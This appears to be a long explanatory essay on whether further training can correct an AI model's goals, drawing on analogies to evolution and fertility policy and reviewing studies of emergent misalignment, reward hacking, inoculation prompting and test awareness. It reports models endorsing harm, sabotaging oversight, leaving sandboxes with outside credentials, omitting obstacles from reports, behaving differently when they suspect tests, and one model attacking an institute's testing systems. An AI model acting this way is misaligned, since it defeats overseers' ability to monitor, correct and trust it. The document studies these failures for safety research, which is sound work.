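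Developers can choose what they train a model to do, whereas culture was never directed at genetic fitness. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to the breeding of dogs. Gradient descent is the procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine a model's behaviour to improve its results. Breeders chose which animals reproduced and the conditions they lived in, and dogs became calmer and friendlier to humans than wolves are. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes the related point that selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can penalize behaviour they don't want.

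This difference favours developers, but they can choose badly. *Selective breeding as a better analogy* mentions models that go along with a distressed user's delusions, partly because developers also trained them to be enjoyable to talk to. A company that sells an assistant has its own aims, just as a government or church does. According to the essay, a model may also understand what its developers want without being motivated by it.

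Training also acts more directly than a subsidy. A child allowance changes what a family can afford, while training changes the parameters that produce the model's behaviour. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares describe training as a much finer form of control than natural selection. The results of selection had to fit in about 750 megabytes of DNA. Gradient descent calculates how to change each of billions or trillions of parameters after every batch of text.

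However, they think this precision could make good motives less likely. Our ancestors benefited from seeming friendly, but genes had little room for detailed instructions on how to fake it, so making people who really cared about their friends was a simple solution. A model has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly in each situation without caring about anyone. They compare this to predicting what a drunk person will say, which doesn't require getting drunk. Direct access to parameters therefore makes behaviour easier to change without guaranteeing a change in motives.

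Testing is a clearer advantage. Developers can train copies of a model with and without a correction, compare them, and start again if the result is bad, whereas Romania had one population and could not repeat the 1960s without Decree 770. But tests are less informative about a system that will keep learning. Byrnes points out that he has seen plenty of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet has little idea what humanity will be like in the far future. Identical copies of a model also share the same faults, so they lack the variety found among human communities, some of which kept large families while others did not.

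Pronatalist officials have the same drives as the people they are trying to influence, and may want careers and small families themselves. AI developers don't automatically share a model's dispositions. This should make them better at noticing and opposing unwanted ones, though it also gives them less insight into what the model is like from within. The advantage shrinks when developers use AI models to write training data or judge answers, because those models may have the same faults as the one being trained.

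### Did evolution fail for its own reasons?

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that evolution's failure had causes that AI developers would have to go out of their way to reproduce. He points out that an animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and selection changes the species only slightly in each generation. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

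He illustrates the size of the change with a rough estimate. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do, too fast for evolution to keep up.

Pope argues that to repeat this, a developer would have to build one learning system inside another, give the inner system an objective that doesn't mention human values, and leave it unsupervised while it does billions of times more learning than the outer one. He thinks this setup is so obviously dangerous that evolution offers few lessons for AI safety.

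Pope also questions whether modern humans are an example of a trained system meeting new conditions. People today learn about the modern world from birth, while their brain circuits keep supplying rewards. So he regards ancient and modern people as different "training runs". On this view, low fertility doesn't show that a finished AI model will behave strangely when users give it unfamiliar tasks.

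This objection weakens the comparison between humans and a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, but it matters less for systems that keep learning. Pope's argument also depends on whether he has identified the right mechanism. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) cites Jan Kulveit's objection that researchers don't agree on which innovation mattered most in human history, with language, imitation and new social structures all candidates.

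Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that Pope's conditions are too strict. To escape control, an inner learner needs only enough of an advantage that the outer process can't correct it, not a billionfold one. It also doesn't have to be wholly unsupervised. Genetic fitness has always limited culture to some degree, since celibate religious communities could not grow through births. This control worked better when culture changed slowly. Mowshowitz adds that if people in different environments are different training runs, their goals depend heavily on the details of their training, which offers little reassurance about AI.

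A commenter under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replied that even causes common to evolution and AI development can have different effects, because the two processes differ in other ways. This is a fair reason not to carry over numbers or timescales from one to the other.

Byrnes's reply is the best because it doesn't rely on evolution. He agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons. He imagines Ev, an intelligent but fallible designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, sees that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed.

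Ev's problem is that humans kept inventing things that gave them options her tests had never included. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. It does not depend on learning being lost at death or on the designer being as slow as natural selection. An AI system that makes its own discoveries could change its conditions in the same way, and its developers might be just as surprised by what it then chose to do.

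The central issue is supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, but developers can watch a system as it works, inspect its internal activity and correct it. Byrnes agrees that this difference is important but doubts that people will stay involved in every step, because a system that must wait for human approval can't do everything its owners want, such as run a company. A commenter on his essay adds that Ev supplied only a few drives, while developers give models a much more detailed account of human wishes, including court decisions and millions of personal stories.

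Pope's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that AI must repeat human history. Byrnes's story still supports a narrower worry, which depends on how much a system can change itself and its surroundings before anyone corrects it.

### Culture among AI systems

Dynomight raises two further problems. Human parents and communities keep teaching people to value children, but nothing obvious does this for an AI system after its developers have given it a goal. Post-training comes before deployment, whereas an Amish adult hears from neighbours every week. Developers could supply something similar through monitoring and regular retraining, but they would have to do it deliberately. Models do learn about human values from human writing, but they can do so without adopting them.

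Dynomight also worries that AI systems might develop a culture of their own. The ideas most likely to be copied would then spread, whether or not they served the developers' goals. A message urging AI systems to copy their code to more servers might spread further than one urging them to please humans. *The Selfish Machine* attributes to Zador and LeCun the argument that AI has no reason to develop a drive for dominance, because natural selection did not produce AI. Dynomight's scenario would answer that argument, since selection could begin after the developers had finished their work.

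There is some evidence that AI agents can form a culture outside the laboratory. In June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test found a small public wiki that they could edit and used it to help each other. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so the wiki was the only way to pass anything on. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*.

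The agents copied whatever was in front of them. Their usernames contained 4,128 word-like pieces, but only 256 different ones. When the wording on a page conflicted with recent wording elsewhere, newcomers followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues describe the choice between two wordings, A and B, with

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of A among the examples already on the page. $\mu_A$ is the probability that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. They interpret these two numbers as the agent's own habits, which its training would have produced.

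The two habits add up to 0.09 on average for terms invented on the wiki, and 0.28 for typography, such as capital letters and number formats. Suppose, as a simplification, that each wave of agents sees only what the previous wave wrote. The gap between the current convention and the mix that the agents' habits favour then shrinks by 9% per wave for invented terms and 28% for typography. It would halve in about seven waves for invented terms and two for typography. Training can therefore pull a culture back towards certain habits, but only weakly when the culture produces something new.

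These results support only part of Dynomight's worry. They show that conventions can outlast the agents that started them, and that whoever writes first has a lot of influence. But plain copying, with no preference for particular words, explained most of the pattern, so the results don't show that ideas that encourage their own copying prevailed. Developers could also use early influence to establish good conventions.

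*Interactive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the worry by modeling agents whose written instructions change and spread when the agents succeed. It also cites reports of goals passing between agents in separate tests through a shared message board. The model is meant to describe a distant future, and the reports don't suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself. *TerraLingua* (2026) found in simulations that agents need shared memory and a suitable environment to build up a culture, and that intelligence or numbers alone are not enough. Limiting shared memory may therefore be a practical safeguard, though it would also make cooperation harder.

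Human culture has always needed living people to carry it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this dependence a weak but real guardrail against the most destructive cultural patterns. A culture that lowers fertility, for example, eventually loses members. If AI agents produced, chose and passed on ideas themselves, a culture could thrive while the people around it did badly.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Robin Hanson argues that people who would never let markets run most of human life may let them run the world of AI. Competition for profit could then remove failing AI cultures quickly enough to end cultural drift, the decline he blames on weak selection between cultures. He thinks people could prevent this by protecting AI from competition because they love it, or by requiring it to follow human culture because they fear it. *The end of culture* adds that drift might be fixed soon after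 AI replaces humans throughout the economy.

Hanson and Dynomight both expect selection to favour AI cultures that spread. Hanson hopes for roughly the outcome Dynomight fears, and he counts laws requiring alignment with human culture as an obstacle. A commenter on his post objects that he uses "adaptive" to mean several different things. An AI culture can be good at earning money for its owners without helping humans to survive, and modern capitalist societies have very low birth rates. Markets would select strongly for profit, so they would keep AI systems on track only where profit and the intended goal coincided.

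### Predictions that experiments could refute

The comparison with evolution is most useful if it predicts something researchers can check soon. The forum post *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* asks for such predictions. One answer notes that attackers often beat defenders in both evolution and machine learning. The human evidence suggests six predictions about post-training.

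A correction should weaken when later training no longer rewards it, as births fell after Spain cancelled its baby bonus. To test this, researchers could train a model to be more honest, then continue training it on tasks where honesty earns no extra reward. A second copy would get the same tasks plus occasional honesty training. The prediction would be wrong if both copies stayed equally honest. It doesn't apply to a model that is no longer being trained, because its parameters don't change.

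Early lessons should last better than late ones. In the Soviet Baltic republics, maternity benefits raised births only among women from religious homes, which suggests that upbringing affected how adults responded to incentives. Researchers could test this in AI by giving two models the same corrective examples, one model throughout training and the other only at the end, then rewarding both for returning to the old behaviour. If the model given the examples only at the end resists just as well, the prediction is wrong.

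Training an AI system not to take one shortcut should do little to stop it from taking a different one. In Kolk and colleagues' model of fertility, families that resisted one low-fertility lifestyle could still adopt the next. Researchers could check this prediction by training an AI system not to exploit one flaw in a test, then giving it a test with an unrelated flaw. The prediction is wrong if the system avoids exploiting the second flaw as reliably as the first.

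If the analogy holds, scores should also improve more than what they are meant to measure. British manufacturers cut the sugar in many drinks to just below the tax threshold, and earlier births can raise a country's fertility rate without making families larger. As post-training continues, the reward model's scores should rise faster than ratings from experts who have more time and information. If the two keep rising together, the human cases are a poor guide on this point.

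*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" for the room a learning system has before an outside process corrects it, and proposes an experiment that trains one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback. Mowshowitz's point about slow and fast cultures implies that the agent with sparse feedback should behave worse in a new situation. Both agents would need the same total amount of feedback, or the result might only show that more feedback works better. If both agents performed equally well in the new situation, that would count against the prediction.

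The last prediction is that a corrected agent will return to its old behaviour more often as more of the notes it shares with other agents show that behaviour. The prediction draws on the Amish and Haredim, who limit contact with people who live differently, and on the agents on the wiki, which copied what they saw. Researchers could test it by setting the share of such notes at zero, 50% and 90%. If the agent behaves the same way at all three levels, its correction doesn't need a protective community.

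## What happens when further training tries to correct an AI model's goals?

Researchers have tested several kinds of correction on AI models. In most of these experiments, they deliberately give a model a fault, try to remove it, and then check how the model behaves in situations that the corrective training didn't cover.

Judging by test results, a small amount of further training often removes almost all of the fault. It is harder to know whether the correction extends to other situations or would survive more training, especially now that models often recognize when they are being tested.

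### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without warning of it. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

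Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, perhaps to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. The model also gave malicious answers more often when it had to write them as code, as it had in training.

The agent in the coin game competently pursued one wrong goal, whereas models with emergent misalignment give harmful answers on many subjects with no apparent goal behind them. The emergent misalignment experiments are therefore better evidence about how easily training can change a model's general character than about how to remove a proxy goal that a model has already learned.

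In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity made them behave better.

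Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose parameters anyone can download. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text during pretraining, the first layer of optimization, and that badly chosen fine-tuning, the second layer, strengthened that tendency.

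Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that the model takes on a coherent villain's character. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models gave widely varying answers, many naming the wrong developer or none. They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's usual character without replacing it. Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken in misaligned models, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

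### How little it takes to reverse

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 training steps, with about 120 examples, only one of its answers (0.1%) was misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

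By the test of level, this is almost a complete success. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Its new training had suppressed the broad side effects without fully removing the original habit. Some other kinds of misconduct also remained slightly above their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

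Tagade and colleagues found a similar reversal for a stranger fault. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. They then averaged four measures:

- false answers to factual questions
- malicious answers to open questions
- willingness to disable a monitoring system
- willingness to frame a colleague for misconduct

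GPT-4.1's average was 0.49 after the first fine-tuning, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Retraining lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the new examples contained correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions or an exercise in which the model had to recognize its own writing. The choice of examples mattered more for two other models, where correct advice usually worked best.

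The retraining was probably easy because the fault was new. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.1 to behave well, so the retraining only had to restore its earlier character. A government trying to raise births has no recent state to restore, because it is working against preferences that have built up over generations. These reversals are therefore weak evidence about whether retraining can correct faults that a model acquires early and keeps throughout its training.

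### Repairs that don't reach everywhere

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a less successful correction. The models in that study had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly, and had become misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations corrected their behaviour in chat, but misconduct persisted in tasks where they worked as agents.

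This seems to conflict with the results of Tagade and colleagues, whose retrained models did well in both agent scenarios. But the faults in those models came from fine-tuning on opinions about art, while the other faults came from reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. The scenarios, which came from the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also gave the models no tools, so they measured only what a model said it would do. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is safe should therefore test it on real agent work.

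Tests can also miss a fault. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active, so examining a model's internal activity may sometimes reveal a problem that its answers don't show. The same feature became more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before misaligned answers appeared.

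The models that learned always to choose option A show how a seemingly harmless habit can survive corrective training and appear in an unexpected setting. Mishra and colleagues asked them to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, one small model chose it 4% of the time before the faulty training and 84% afterwards. Corrective training on mathematics questions with shuffled answers reduced this only to 70%. When the researchers swapped the two options, the model never chose killing.

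The model chose the answer involving murder because it preferred the letter A, not murder itself. This was only one question, and the other models were less affected. In a slightly larger model, the faulty training raised the share of harmful choices from 4% to 26%, but most of the larger models stayed near 0%. The model that reached 26% also recovered on mathematics, where the share of problems in which it reasoned correctly but picked the wrong option fell from 66% to under 1%.

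### Teaching good conduct directly

If bad lessons spread beyond their subject, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The conversations covered 12 areas, including law, education and engineering. A comparison model had the same amount of training but used only the usual data.

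The model with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the new conversations to health. The resulting model still beat its comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for good conduct rose from 0.136 to 0.400, out of a maximum of 1.

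In another version of the experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, which serve a company's own aims because customers pay for them. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. A company therefore has to reward the good conduct it wants, because it can't rely on that conduct to appear as a by-product of making its assistant more useful, much as a government that wants more workers can't rely on getting larger families.

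### Do models drift back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a built-in tendency to return to their earlier behaviour, which they call elasticity. Developers use far more text in initial training than in post-training. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, it should lose more of what it learned from the smaller set. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further:

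$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the initial and corrective data, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure how far the disturbance moves the model away from each. If the initial data is 1,000 times as large as the corrective data, the model moves 1,000 times as far from the corrective data as from the initial data. This relationship depends on strong simplifying assumptions, including one about how the data is distributed, so the experiments matter more than the exact ratio.

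In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Part of the gap could also be because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

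Their other experiment is more worrying. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster under a small amount of unsafe training. The decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour, and it was steeper in larger models and in models with more initial training. However, the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

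Training a model to be unsafe is a harsher test than no longer rewarding safety. It resembles a government that pays people to have children and then taxes them for it, whereas Spain only cancelled its bonus. Ji and colleagues therefore show that a correction can be easy to undo, but not that it would fade during unrelated training.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo their correction by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on five tests.

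| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice. They differed mainly on the other three tests, where the beneficial training kept most of the damage from spreading. This training limited how much the model generalized from bad lessons more than it stopped the model from learning them.

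An important weakness of this comparison is that the model in the middle column had no reinforcement learning, so any long period of such training might have given similar protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this. Their comparison using prompts instead of fine-tuning was fairer. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score by 0.251 but the beneficially trained model's by only 0.119. An instruction to be careful improved both models by about the same amount, so the beneficial training hadn't just made the model ignore instructions.

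The two studies differ on whether more good training makes a model more or less resistant to bad training. They used different methods and models of very different sizes, and Ji and colleagues mainly measured the behaviour that the bad training targeted. The beneficial training that Jagadeesh and colleagues used didn't help much on that kind of measure either.

Training can also bypass attempts to block a bad trait inside the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier methods that penalized a model during fine-tuning for internal activity linked to misalignment. In one, training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. The other failed because the model came to represent the same trait in a different way. The paper's own method removes the relevant activity completely, and the trait didn't return on a second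 pass. Two passes are a short trial, though, and other researchers have found that some behaviour deliberately trained into models can survive safety training.

### Stepping in while the disposition forms

Preventing a bad disposition may be easier than removing it. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model to misbehave during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested it by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the researchers began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and left out that instruction after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

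This seems to happen because the instruction already explains the Spanish. Training changes a model most when the examples are surprising, and Spanish is not surprising from an assistant that has just been told to speak it, so the model has less to learn about how to behave in general.

Tan and colleagues then gave models the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while fine-tuning them on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the instruction prevented most of the emergent misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention flaws in the code had no such effect. This fits what Betley and colleagues found, that insecure code does little broader harm when the user has asked for it.

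Inoculation prompting does not remove the bad behaviour completely. Some instructions given after training, including "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. The method may therefore have only tied the disposition to certain prompts, changing the models' behaviour but not their motives. Tagade and colleagues got better results by also adding the model's own statements about itself to the training data. This made misconduct less likely even under prompts that resembled the inoculation, but at the highest dose it required 50% more training examples.

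Training a model on good examples before bad ones is less dependable. Tagade and colleagues tried the same kinds of harmless training as a preventive measure, and the results varied by model and subject. Training on correct financial or medical advice even made one model more misaligned when it was later trained to give risky financial advice. Training a model to recognize its own writing was the only kind that never made misalignment substantially worse. The prediction that early lessons last better than late ones therefore has mixed support so far, and the type of lesson seems to matter as much as its timing.

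For proxies like the one in the coin example, developers can instead look for situations that expose the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as looking for the cheese. They compared standard training, which uses a fixed mixture of mazes, with training that concentrates on mazes where the agent has high regret:

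$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible score} - \text{agent's score}$$

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 995 of 1,000 mazes, and finding it is worth 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner scores an average of 0.995, which looks excellent. Its regret is 0 in those 995 mazes but 1 in each of the other five. A training program that searches for mazes with high regret will give the agent many more like those five, until always going to the corner no longer scores well.

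In two of three tasks, standard training produced agents that followed the proxy unless about 10% of the mazes exposed it. In the cheese task, every regret-based method succeeded when only 1% of the mazes did. The best method worked in all three tasks even when just one maze in 100,000 exposed the proxy, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. In a harder task with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate this score did worse than standard training. The agent seldom scored well by luck in the mazes that exposed the proxy, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

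The approach also assumes that developers can create situations that reveal the model's goals and reward the right behaviour in them. This is simple in a maze but will be much harder for an assistant that does legal or scientific work, where even experts may disagree about the right answer.

Developers could also change the initial training data. If bad fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model learned from stories about villains, removing some of those stories might help. Ji and colleagues think cleaning the initial data could make a model easier to shape, but they consider it too expensive. Cleaning the data might also leave a model with a poorer understanding of the misconduct it is supposed to avoid.

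### Models that recognize tests

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in ordinary use. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also became more likely to recognize when they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly for that reason.

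An example with mostly invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during evaluation, the measured rate of misconduct will be

$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 10\% \approx 1.4\%$$

If it suspects a test only 20% of the time in ordinary use, the real rate will be 8.2%, about six times as high.

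*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in an evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave normally. Nobody knows how much this belief changes a model's behaviour, which is what developers most need to know.

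Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 look encouraging. The company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted computing environment they were not supposed to leave. According to Help Net Security (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But its outputs expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 also differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training caused the improvement.

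OpenAI's results for its latest models are more mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped them from doing the work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions, which helps users, but the correction works only while the instructions are there.

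OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misconduct. Because this monitoring covers ordinary work, it is harder for a model to single it out and behave differently.

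But monitoring is becoming less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, an agent's written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reveals what the agent is about to do.

An incident at UK AISI shows what a monitor may have to catch. The institute had set up a test of hacking ability incorrectly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The model may well have known it was being tested, but in this case that didn't make it behave any better.
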